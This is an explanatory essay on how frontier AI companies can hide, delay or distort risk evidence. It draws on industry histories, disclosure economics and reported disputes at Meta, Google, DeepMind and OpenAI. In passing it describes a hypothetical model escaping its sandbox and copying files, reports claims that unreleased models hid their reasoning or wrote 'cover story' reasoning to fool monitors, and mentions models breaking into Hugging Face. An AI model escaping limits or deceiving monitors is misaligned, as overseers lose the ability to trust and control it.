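# How AI companies can suppress evidence of risk

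## Risk evidence, who holds it, and when withholding it counts as suppression

Companies that build artificial intelligence also produce much of what people know about its dangers. They test their models before release, keep logs of what the models do, and employ many of the researchers who study how the models fail. Risk evidence is any test result, incident record, study or informed opinion that bears on how dangerous an AI system is. Suppression means preventing, hiding or distorting risk evidence that others need to judge a danger. It can be legal, since a company that avoids an experiment because the result might be embarrassing has usually broken no law. Suppression matters most at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

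### From a test to the public

A hypothetical case shows where evidence of risk can be lost. Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company gives an unreleased model a long programming task inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model escapes and copies files from another machine. This is a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI agent acts outside the limits its developer set. A manager could have prevented this evidence from ever existing by cancelling the test and giving the computers to another team.

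If an engineer plans to write a memo arguing that a model is not safe to release, a manager might ask to talk by phone instead. If the engineer does write it, the company's lawyers might ask staff to route such memos through them, hoping to bring them under legal privilege, the rule that lets a company keep communications made for legal advice out of court and away from regulators. The memo may also be deleted when the company's systems clear out old messages. The company issues a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting records, only once it expects a lawsuit or an investigation.

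Then the company writes its risk report, an argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. The writers can leave out the escape, call it a software fault, or publish late. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Neither case proves that anyone hid a bad result, but for those weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested its model at all.

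A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims, might catch the omission. But it will probably have signed a non-disclosure agreement that forbids it from revealing confidential information, and the company may have a redaction right, a contractual right to remove non-public information from the evaluator's report before publication. A careful evaluator adds a redaction statement telling readers whether the company removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it.

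Whether a regulator hears about the escape depends on what the company must report or has promised to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists the voluntary promises companies had made at the time. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more protection than its "ASL-2" security and safety standard. Google DeepMind said that it "aims to share information" with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated material risk. Both promises apply only after the company itself judges that a model has crossed the relevant threshold, so a finding that never reaches the people making that judgment won't trigger a notification.

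If the engineer takes the evidence to a regulator, that may count as a protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. Going to a newspaper is riskier. An engineer who has left the company may also have signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticising the company even with public facts.

### Why outsiders depend on the company

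Outsiders can question a company's released chatbots but not the models it keeps to itself, and the gap in capability between the two seems to be large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and said the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or written "cover story" reasoning to satisfy human monitors.

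The public has also learned that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Any competent mathematician can check a proof, but to check a claim about how the same model behaves in a safety test, someone needs the model, or at least the logs.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, also concluded that frontier laboratories have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Public records supply little of this information. The AI Incident Database holds more than 2,000 reports, but it covers tangible harms from deployed systems and does not track near misses or anticipated risks (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*), so it would not include the engineer's sandbox escape.

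Companies in older industries, such as chemicals, have to decide to study their products' effects, whereas many digital products collect data on their users simply by running. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) compare this situation to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private. They say burying internal research is perhaps the simplest way for an industry to hold back evidence, and the hardest to detect.

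### Ezell and Bucknall's classification

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort the ways a firm can obstruct risk evidence into four groups. The groups are useful because each calls for a different remedy.

Information generation concerns which research a firm does, and how. In 1978 a DuPont physician found that employees who worked near Teflon had raised liver enzymes at nearly four times the rate of a comparison group. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) reports that DuPont had the tests re-evaluated at two laboratories. The results followed similar trends, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently. DuPont chose the more permissive range, which let it report internally, without falsifying any data, that there was "no conclusive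 evidence" of a work-related health problem.

Information visibility concerns who can see an existing result. The Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* describes how the drug company left safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia out of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2001 and 2007. The missing data included two studies the company had done because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart.

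Perceived credibility is whether people believe the evidence once they have it. In 1954, tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the harm of smoking, while research they funded privately confirmed it. Bommasani and colleagues quote one executive who wrote, "Doubt is our product". A company can also gain credibility by publishing its work under a respected outsider's name. After a paper reported a trial of the painkiller Vioxx, the paper's first author said that staff at Merck, the drug's maker, had written the initial version and then sent it to him for editing. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts that the published article omitted the deaths of some participants.

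The last group, information acknowledgment, covers a firm's refusal to recognise a risk documented in its own files. DuPont surveyed pregnancies among workers exposed to C8, a chemical used in making Teflon, and found that two of eight babies had birth defects. It moved women away from the chemical and presented the move as a precaution. A 1981 memo told employees, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." Two cases among eight births cannot establish a cause, so the statement may have been literally defensible, but it left employees unaware of the two babies.

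Ezell and Bucknall also name seven groups of policy options:

1. improving scientific oversight
2. altering liability and immunity rules
3. externalising risk assessments, so that someone other than the developer carries them out
4. limiting confidentiality protections
5. protecting people who report risk information, such as whistleblowers
6. expanding legal privileges
7. mandating experimentation

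The sixth option, privilege, looks out of place because it keeps documents secret. The usual argument for it is that a company will investigate itself more honestly if opponents cannot use the findings in court. Privilege conflicts with the fourth option, so a legislature would have to decide which records fall under which rule. Mandated experiments address the problem of DuPont's liver tests better than whistleblower protection does, because a whistleblower can only reveal results that exist.

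### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Publishing everything would also be dangerous. The questions in a good test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons are partly a guide to making them. Details of an unpatched software flaw help attackers, and details of how a company guards its models help thieves. Training methods are trade secrets that are expensive to develop. Logs contain users' private messages.

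These reasons justify withholding particular information from particular people, but seldom from everyone. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that commercially sensitive details of training should go only to governments, while evidence on risks and safeguards should also reach other developers and independent experts. They admit the line between these categories is blurry, because a technique for controlling a model can also contribute to its capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry's association, wants reporting channels to be precisely scoped and tailored to specific impacts.

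A company can use a legitimate reason for withholding evidence as a cover for suppressing it. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children, partly by deleting evidence. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta answered that any such deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. Deletions for either reason would leave the same evidence missing from the files.

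### Four questions that separate secrecy from suppression

Whether withholding counts as suppression depends partly on whether the material would change readers' view of the danger. Removing an employee's name or a server address from a report would not, but removing the one test that the model failed could.

Whether withholding evidence counts as suppression depends partly on whether the company disclosed that it was withholding something. Readers who see a blacked-out paragraph know that something is missing and can ask about it. The FDA had no such signal when data were missing from the Avandia reports.

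It matters who decides to withhold evidence, because a safety team, a lawyer, an executive with a launch date and an outside panel have different things to lose. In 1991 DuPont itself decided that it did not have to notify the US Environmental Protection Agency about C8, on the ground that no health hazard existed "based on the information we have".

The most important question is probably whether anyone independent, with no stake in the answer, could see the evidence, because outsiders cannot judge the importance of something they have never seen. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for refusing access than it used to be. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that kept both the test questions and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) confidential. MINT Research's *Frontier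 AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that both sides approved the code in advance, the encrypted questions and weights went into a secure enclave (a protected area of Google's hardware), and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This was a pilot on a small model that was already public, and checking an unreleased flagship model, with its logs and internal studies, would be much harder.

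The answers to the four questions are often mixed. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it redacted key sections of the risk report, so readers knew that something was missing. In its policy, Anthropic promised outside reviewers a private version, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own evaluation. Yet *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) notes that third parties still could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims. Judged by the four questions, this looks much more like secrecy than suppression, though readers cannot check how important the missing passages are.

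Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, that would limit how authors can use claims that readers must take on trust. Authors would publish their evidence by default, or show it to a confidential panel if publication were dangerous. Authors who could show it to nobody could still mention the claim, but could not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. The rule's main attraction is that nobody would have to prove a motive for withholding evidence. However, it would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, and a company can release a model without submitting one.

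### The complaint that companies advertise risk

Some critics think AI companies talk about danger too much. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with the cigarette executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the science on smoking by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, flood public debate with possible future catastrophes, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and makes the companies look like the only ones able to handle their own inventions. His main example is the March 2023 call for a moratorium on new language models, which Elon Musk and other executives backed, though none of them stopped developing models. Within months the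 President of the European Commission was repeating the language of existential risk and praising voluntary rules.

The timing fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it would also fit executives who were sincerely worried and unwilling to stop alone. He offers no internal document showing the motive, and he thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. Events have also weakened his claim that the warnings rest more on films than on facts. By November 2026, Mills could list a real case in which unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

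Still, his complaint is compatible with suppression. A chief executive can say that AI might one day end civilisation without revealing anything about last month's test of a particular model, and the general warning may even make the executive seem candid. Such warnings do rule out a simple comparison with tobacco. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil firms they studied.

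### Grades of proof

Accusations of suppression come with very different backing, from the ruling of a court down to a story about what could happen.

A court finding is the strongest evidence of suppression, because a judge has heard both sides. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that tobacco companies had deceived the public for 50 years. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her: "They suppressed research, they destroyed documents". But a finding covers only the parties and acts it names. Kessler did not hold Liggett, another cigarette maker, liable.

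A company's admission comes next. GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to withholding the Avandia data, and a court sentenced it in July 2012, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012). OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six incidents of concerning model behaviour in September 2026 under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). A voluntary admission is good evidence that the listed events happened, but the company chose the list and may have left others out.

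Reporters and researchers can learn from a document what someone wrote at the time, but they seldom see the whole file. Gaber and colleagues worked from 39 documents, which a lawyer who had sued DuPont obtained through litigation.

An allegation is a claim that no court has upheld and the company has not admitted. Claims made in lawsuits or by unnamed sources are allegations, including those in Mills, however many sources there are. Most settled claims are also allegations. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay more than $16 million, in penalties and environmental projects, over charges that mostly concerned its failure to report risk information. The trade magazine ENR reported that it did so "without any admission of liability". The memos about C8 are therefore better proof of what DuPont knew than the settlement is.

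The lowest category is the hypothetical, a method that would work but that nobody has shown a company using, such as the engineer's sandbox escape. Ezell and Bucknall write only that AI firms "may have incentives" to preclude, conceal or distort risk information, which is a reason to look for cases but is not itself a case.

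## Why a company can gain from missing evidence

An AI company can gain by suppressing evidence of risk when outsiders can't tell whether it has any. If they know the evidence exists, sensible outsiders will assume the worst about whatever the company leaves out, so it may as well disclose everything. Economists first made this argument about sellers who keep quiet about a product's faults, a question they began to study in the early 1980s.

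### The unravelling argument

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. He may not lie about the number but may leave a box unlabelled. Buyers can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, they can take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he reveals the true number.

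The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose the test gives a score v between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest and every score is equally likely. Customers, investors and regulators treat a company according to their best estimate of v, and they know that every company has its result. If only companies scoring above 0.5 published, they would estimate the silent companies' scores at 0.25, the average of the scores below 0.5. Companies scoring between 0.25 and 0.5 would then do better by publishing, which would lower the estimate for the rest to 0.125, and so on until only a company scoring 0 would lose nothing by staying silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

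Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". He noted that the result requires the buyer to be able to verify both facts about the product and the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested modelling a salesman who holds an unknown number of facts, but did not pursue the idea.

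### Dye's reply

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One of his answers was that managers sometimes have nothing to disclose, and investors can't distinguish them from managers who are withholding bad news. As far as anyone knows, a company without a result is average, so a company that hides a bad result can appear to have none and get a better rating than it deserves. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, write that such a company can "ride on the coattails" of companies that don't know their own risk.

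Those companies would like to prove their ignorance, but that is hard to do. An outside auditor can confirm that a test took place and what it found, but it is much harder to confirm that no test took place anywhere in the company. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors can't do it. A government has a better chance, since it can subpoena files and question staff under oath.

Outsiders were in the position Dye described while they waited for Google's safety results on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

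### How much a company can hide

The size of the effect is easy to work out for the same safety test. Let p be the chance that the company has a result, and suppose it publishes when v exceeds some threshold t. The audience then meets silence in two situations:

- The company has no result. This has probability 1 − p, and the average safety is ½.
- The company has a result below t. This has probability pt, and the average safety is t/2.

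The audience's average estimate after silence is therefore

[(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt].

This estimate must equal t. If silence earned the company more than t, it would also hide scores slightly above t, and if silence earned less, it would publish scores slightly below. Setting the expression equal to t and collecting terms gives

pt² = (1 − p)(1 − 2t).

Adding (1 − p)t² to both sides turns this into

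t² = (1 − p)(1 − t)².

Now write s for the square root of 1 − p. Taking square roots gives t = s(1 − t), and so

t = s/(1 + s).

Because every score is equally likely, the company withholds a share t of its results. The chance of silence, (1 − p) + pt, simplifies to s, so the share of silent companies that are hiding a result is 1 − s.

| Chance that the company has a result (p) | Share of results withheld (t) | Share of silent companies hiding a result (1 − s) |
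|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 90% |

Even when outsiders are 99% sure that a result exists, the company can hide the worst 9% of results. Testing is much more common in the second row of the table than in the first, but the number of hidden results is nearly the same, at about 21 or 22 for every 100 companies. That number falls substantially only when outsiders are nearly certain that a result exists.

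The audience's estimates are correct on average, but companies that hide bad results still gain at the expense of companies that never tested. At p = 0.5, the audience rates both groups at 0.41, although the hidden results average 0.21 and the untested companies should be rated 0.5.

### What each method of suppression changes

Steering research and discouraging staff from recording their opinions affect whether evidence is created at all. A company that never runs a test has no result to leak, and if outsiders know that it seldom tests, p is low and silence does it little harm. The company gains less if outsiders suspect that it skipped the test because it expected to fail. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a decision not to investigate is itself bad news when firms start with different beliefs about their own risk. Deleting records removes evidence that did exist, and leaves any employee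 who remembers it with less to support their account.

Other methods keep outsiders from knowing that evidence exists. A company can withhold an incident, bind a tester to a non-disclosure agreement so broad that the tester can't mention having run a test, or cut a paragraph from a report without marking the cut. With a redaction statement, readers would know that something had been removed.

Restricting outside testers can leave nobody able to check a company's evidence. Grossman's argument works for the number of oranges in a box, which a third party can count, but not for a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. If nobody can check a safety score, every company can claim a high one, and a sensible audience will keep its estimate at 0.5 whatever it hears. Grossman's substitute was a warranty, such as a lawyer's offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. An AI company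 could offer to pay for any harm its model does, but the offer is worth little if the harm exceeds the company's assets.

A published result may also be only one of many that the company obtained. Milgrom showed that if a buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, the salesman picks the most favourable ones. If a company ran ten unrelated tests with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best score would average 0.91. An audience can allow for this if it knows there were ten tests, but it often won't know. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that suspicion about undisclosed follow-up tests can damage the credibility of the party reporting the results. A company that reports everything therefore has a reason to let someone verify that it has.

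The last quantity is the loss from revealing evidence. Non-disparagement clauses increase this loss for former employees, who might have to give up money to speak. A company might give away a trade secret or expose a security weakness. Suppose everyone knows that the company has a result, but publishing it causes the company a loss c, measured on the same scale as v. The company now gets t/2 by staying silent, so it publishes only if v − c is larger than that, which makes the threshold 2c. If c is 0.1, the company withholds a fifth of its results, even though everyone knows they exist. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, Smith considers such losses the more likely explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information, as when firms black out parts of contracts that they must file with the US securities regulator. In the model, a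 company also has a reason to exaggerate the harm from publishing, because its silence looks innocent if people believe the harm is large.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A law could require companies to publish whatever they find, but a company can comply by not running tests. If the same company has not yet run a test and must publish any result, its score might turn out to be 0.9 or 0.1, but the average over all possible scores is 0.5, which the audience would have assumed without a test. The test therefore costs money and, on average, does not raise the audience's estimate of the score.

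Now suppose publication is optional and the audience infers nothing from silence. The company publishes scores above 0.5, which average 0.75, and hides the rest, so the audience's estimate stays at 0.5 when nothing is published. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the estimate averages 0.625. This is a gain of 0.125, and the company benefits from testing if the test costs less than that.

A suspicious audience strengthens this incentive. With p at 0.5, an untested company gets only 0.41. If it tests and keeps the option of silence, it gets 0.59 on average, a gain of 0.17. Polinsky and Shavell prove more generally that optional disclosure makes testing more valuable, both because the company can hide a bad result and because it does worse if it has no result to show.

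The example overstates how much a duty to publish would reduce testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company that must publish its results still gains something from testing, because it can set its price to suit the result. An AI company also tests to find faults it can repair. So a duty to publish should reduce testing but not end it.

Polinsky and Shavell show that a duty to disclose can leave the public either worse or better off. Optional disclosure leads to more tests, but the public hears only the good results. In their model, the benefit comes from people who buy a safe product they would otherwise have avoided. With a dangerous AI system, the public mostly needs the bad results, so this benefit does not seem worth losing them. Optional disclosure has another possible benefit that the model leaves out, which is that a company might quietly fix a fault it would never have looked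 for under a duty to disclose.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favorable to disclosure duties. In that model, people spend too much on acquiring information when they are free to keep silent about it, and a duty on sellers to disclose is desirable. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, explain that Shavell's argument assumes the buyer and seller know the same amount before anyone investigates. When the owner starts out knowing more, as an AI company surely does about its own model, the duty no longer produces the best outcome.

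The obvious fix is to require companies to run tests as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, it should make them publish everything. But real testing rules have gaps. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. A list of required AI tests would probably have worse gaps, because AI models change faster than these products. Rules that require companies to report incidents have less of this problem, since an incident can happen whether or not anyone ran a test, but someone still has to be watching for it.

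The argument that liability makes disclosure unnecessary applies poorly to harm that kills people or bankrupts the firm. The argument relies on strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm regardless of how careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers under strict liability don't care about the risk because they expect full compensation.

### Leaks, trusting readers and divided companies

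The models treat a company as a single person who can keep a secret, but real companies have staff who talk to outsiders. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold fewer results as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A rumour that a study exists can therefore be useful even if nobody learns what it found.

Leaks of the results themselves can lead a company to try to hide more of them. Suppose p is 0.9, half of all hidden results leak, and a leak harms the company only by showing the audience the true score. An audience that has heard no leak will then trust silence a little more. This makes hiding more attractive, so the company tries to withhold 30% of its results instead of 24%. Half of those leak, so 15% stay hidden. Leaks still reduce the share of results that stay hidden, but by less than half. A company that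 expected punishment for concealment would hide fewer results.

A leak can also expose the concealment. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes managers who stay silent until investors learn of bad news from another source, and then release information showing that it is not as bad as feared. The release calms investors, but it also proves that the managers had the information all along.

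Trusting readers make it easier for a company to hide results. If half the audience treats silence as uninformative and the other half reasons as Grossman's buyers do, the company can hide a third of its results even when everyone knows it has them. Unravelling requires an audience that is sceptical as well as informed, and a busy customer choosing a chatbot probably never asks which tests are missing.

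People within a company also want different things. A researcher may want to publish a bad result that an executive would rather withhold, and an executive who tells the public there is no evidence of a problem may never have heard of the researcher's test. Smith notes that managers in the standard models care only about the short-term share price, whereas real managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or avoid a lawsuit. Either motive could help explain why OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six incidents in September 2026.

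Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, in *How often do managers withhold information?*, estimated how often managers withhold information in one well-measured setting, companies' forecasts of their own annual earnings. Managers faced some obstacle to disclosure 35% of the time. When they had information, they withheld it 17% of the time, and 24% of managers who stayed silent were withholding something. If those obstacles all meant having no result to disclose, the worked example would give a withholding rate of 37% for managers who had information, more than twice the estimate.

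Safety results may well be easier to hide than earnings. A company has to publish its earnings after the year ends, which soon exposes a manager who withheld information, but nothing similar requires it to publish internal safety tests. A bad result can also become harmless to the company with time. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), a sender whose evidence carries a date releases bad news only once it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the present. An AI company that replaces its models every few months would reach that point quickly.

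## Steering research and blocking publication

An unwelcome finding may go unpublished because nobody funds the study, managers narrow its question or stop it midway, internal reviewers delay or rewrite the paper, or the company breaks up the team. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, because all they see is that there is no paper. The later steps leave more evidence, such as files from a half-finished study or an edited draft. An unfunded study leaves at most a rejected proposal.

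### Choosing the questions

The best available evidence on what companies choose to study comes from counting what they publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use them, such as bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use.

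Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid research that could hurt their products. Their comparison with universities makes this less clear, because universities have no chatbot to sell and their figure was still only 6%, against 4% for the companies. Safety and reliability also made up roughly a sixth of the companies' output, but only an eighth of the universities'. Lack of data could explain the universities' low figure, since they can't see how people use commercial chatbots, but it can't explain the companies' figure, because they hold those logs. Still, a count of published papers can't show whether the missing studies were never funded or were finished and withheld by a company.

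Narrowing a research question is harder to detect than refusing to fund it. Suppose a researcher proposes to follow 5,000 chatbot users for six months to see whether heavy use makes them lonelier. Her manager instead approves a test of whether the model encourages lonely users to see their friends. The company gets a true and publishable result about loneliness, but still doesn't know whether its product makes users lonelier. A manager might also choose the smaller study simply because it costs less.

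### A study stopped midway: Project Mercury

The clearest case of a stopped study comes from social media rather than AI. In 2020, scientists at Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of "deactivating" Facebook. The study, code-named Project Mercury, became public in November 2025. US school districts had sued several social media companies, including Meta, and court papers from the case described the study without redactions (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, Reuters). The districts had obtained the documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant records. According to the internal documents that Carrier Management (2025) quotes, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

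Meta agrees that it stopped the study but disputes the reason. The plaintiffs say it did so because the result was bad for the company, and that it dismissed the findings internally as tainted by the media narrative about social media, according to Neowin's *Meta allegedly hid research findings related to mental health*. At least one researcher on the project disagreed with that dismissal and argued that the survey did point to a causal link between Facebook use and stress from social comparison. TechSpot reports that staff likened Meta's handling of the data to the tobacco industry's conduct. A Meta spokesman said the company stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, and that it had worked diligently to make its products safer, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025).

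Meta's point about the media narrative has some merit. People who give up Facebook know that they have given it up, and anyone who has read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and then say so. But researchers could test for this by asking participants beforehand what they expect, or by having a comparison group give up some other app for the week. Meta called off further work and left its own objection untested, which is the weakest part of its defence.

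The plaintiffs also say that Meta kept the results from Congress and said it had no definitive evidence of harm to teenagers, especially girls. How misleading that was depends partly on who took part in the study, because a result about Facebook users in general would be only indirect evidence about teenage girls. The internal documents are good evidence of what Meta's staff found and wrote, but the plaintiffs chose which passages to quote, and the claim about why executives ended the project is still an allegation.

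### Rewriting papers at Google

Companies commonly review their researchers' papers before publication, at least to catch trade secrets. In 2020 Google added a further review for "sensitive topics", Reuters reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), drawing on internal communications and interviews. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis, so the review could change what they studied as well as what they published. The sensitive topics also included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020).

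In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper covered software that recommends content on services like YouTube. According to Reuters, quoted in a blog post by Hasnain, a draft included "concerns" that such software can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version replaced that passage. Shortly before publication, a senior manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean they should "hide from the real challenges".

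Google declined to comment to Reuters, but the reporters, Dave and Dastin, found that it had explained its reasoning on an internal page for research staff, which said that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. The reporters heard the manager's instruction read out from internal correspondence, which is good evidence that Google tried to change the paper's tone. We have less reason to think that it removed a measurement, since the draft's warning was closer to an informed opinion. Still, readers lost that opinion without knowing that the draft had included it.

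The review came to light in December 2020, the same month as a public dispute over the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* noted that Google was already facing criticism for allegedly firing her. She and several co-authors had written a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment. Gebru said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

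Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work, such as research on making models more efficient. Reviewers often ask for revisions because of missing citations, but that is a rather weak reason to demand that a paper be withdrawn. The paper passed peer review and appeared at an academic conference in 2021, so anyone can now check Dean's objection against the text, which people outside the company can't do with most blocked papers.

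### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former research scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals.

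Delaying publication for six months is reasonable to protect a new training technique, but it is a long time to hold back a paper about a flaw in a particular model, since the company may have replaced the model by then.

Commercial rivalry explains only part of what the researchers described. Google DeepMind held back work in which its own models performed worse, but it also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A company that only wanted to look better than its rivals would have published the work on OpenAI's models. Perhaps managers wanted to avoid a public quarrel with OpenAI, but users of those models would still have wanted to see the paper.

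Strict publication rules can also drive researchers away. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, showing that DeepMind used to add about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, but was adding only about two by August 2026. A quarter of those who had left in the previous year went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with rivals making better offers.

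### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The best-known dispute at OpenAI is about research on jobs. In December 2025 WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left the company that September after growing frustrated with limits on publishing. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's summary of the WIRED report, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). WIRED's sources said at least one other member of the team had left. People speaking anonymously said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job displacement and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

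Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that WIRED saw. "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them," he wrote. He argued that OpenAI releases AI as well as studying it, so people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes. Rob Friedlander, a spokesman, denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, in 2024.

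Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should publish bad news and also work on remedies, or that bad news should wait until there is a remedy. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on unpublished work at AI companies, quotes a former OpenAI policy researcher who described something like the second rule, saying it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. Such a rule could delay a paper on mass job losses indefinitely, because nobody has a solution ready.

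Chatterji's reporting line gives some support to Cunningham's complaint. He reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes as an expert in damage control. An economist can do honest work under such a manager, but someone whose job is to protect the company's reputation then has influence over whether the work is published.

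Miles Brundage, who had been head of policy research at OpenAI, complained about publication limits when he left in October 2024, a year before Cunningham did. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that OpenAI was so high-profile that it was hard to publish on all the topics important to him, and that "the constraints have become too much". He also called some publishing constraints in industry reasonable and mentioned that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. He had other reasons to leave, including a wish to be less biased. His account is stronger evidence than the anonymous ones because he signed it and included points in OpenAI's favour. He doesn't identify any finding that OpenAI suppressed, and neither do the eWeek and Gizmodo reports on Cunningham's departure.

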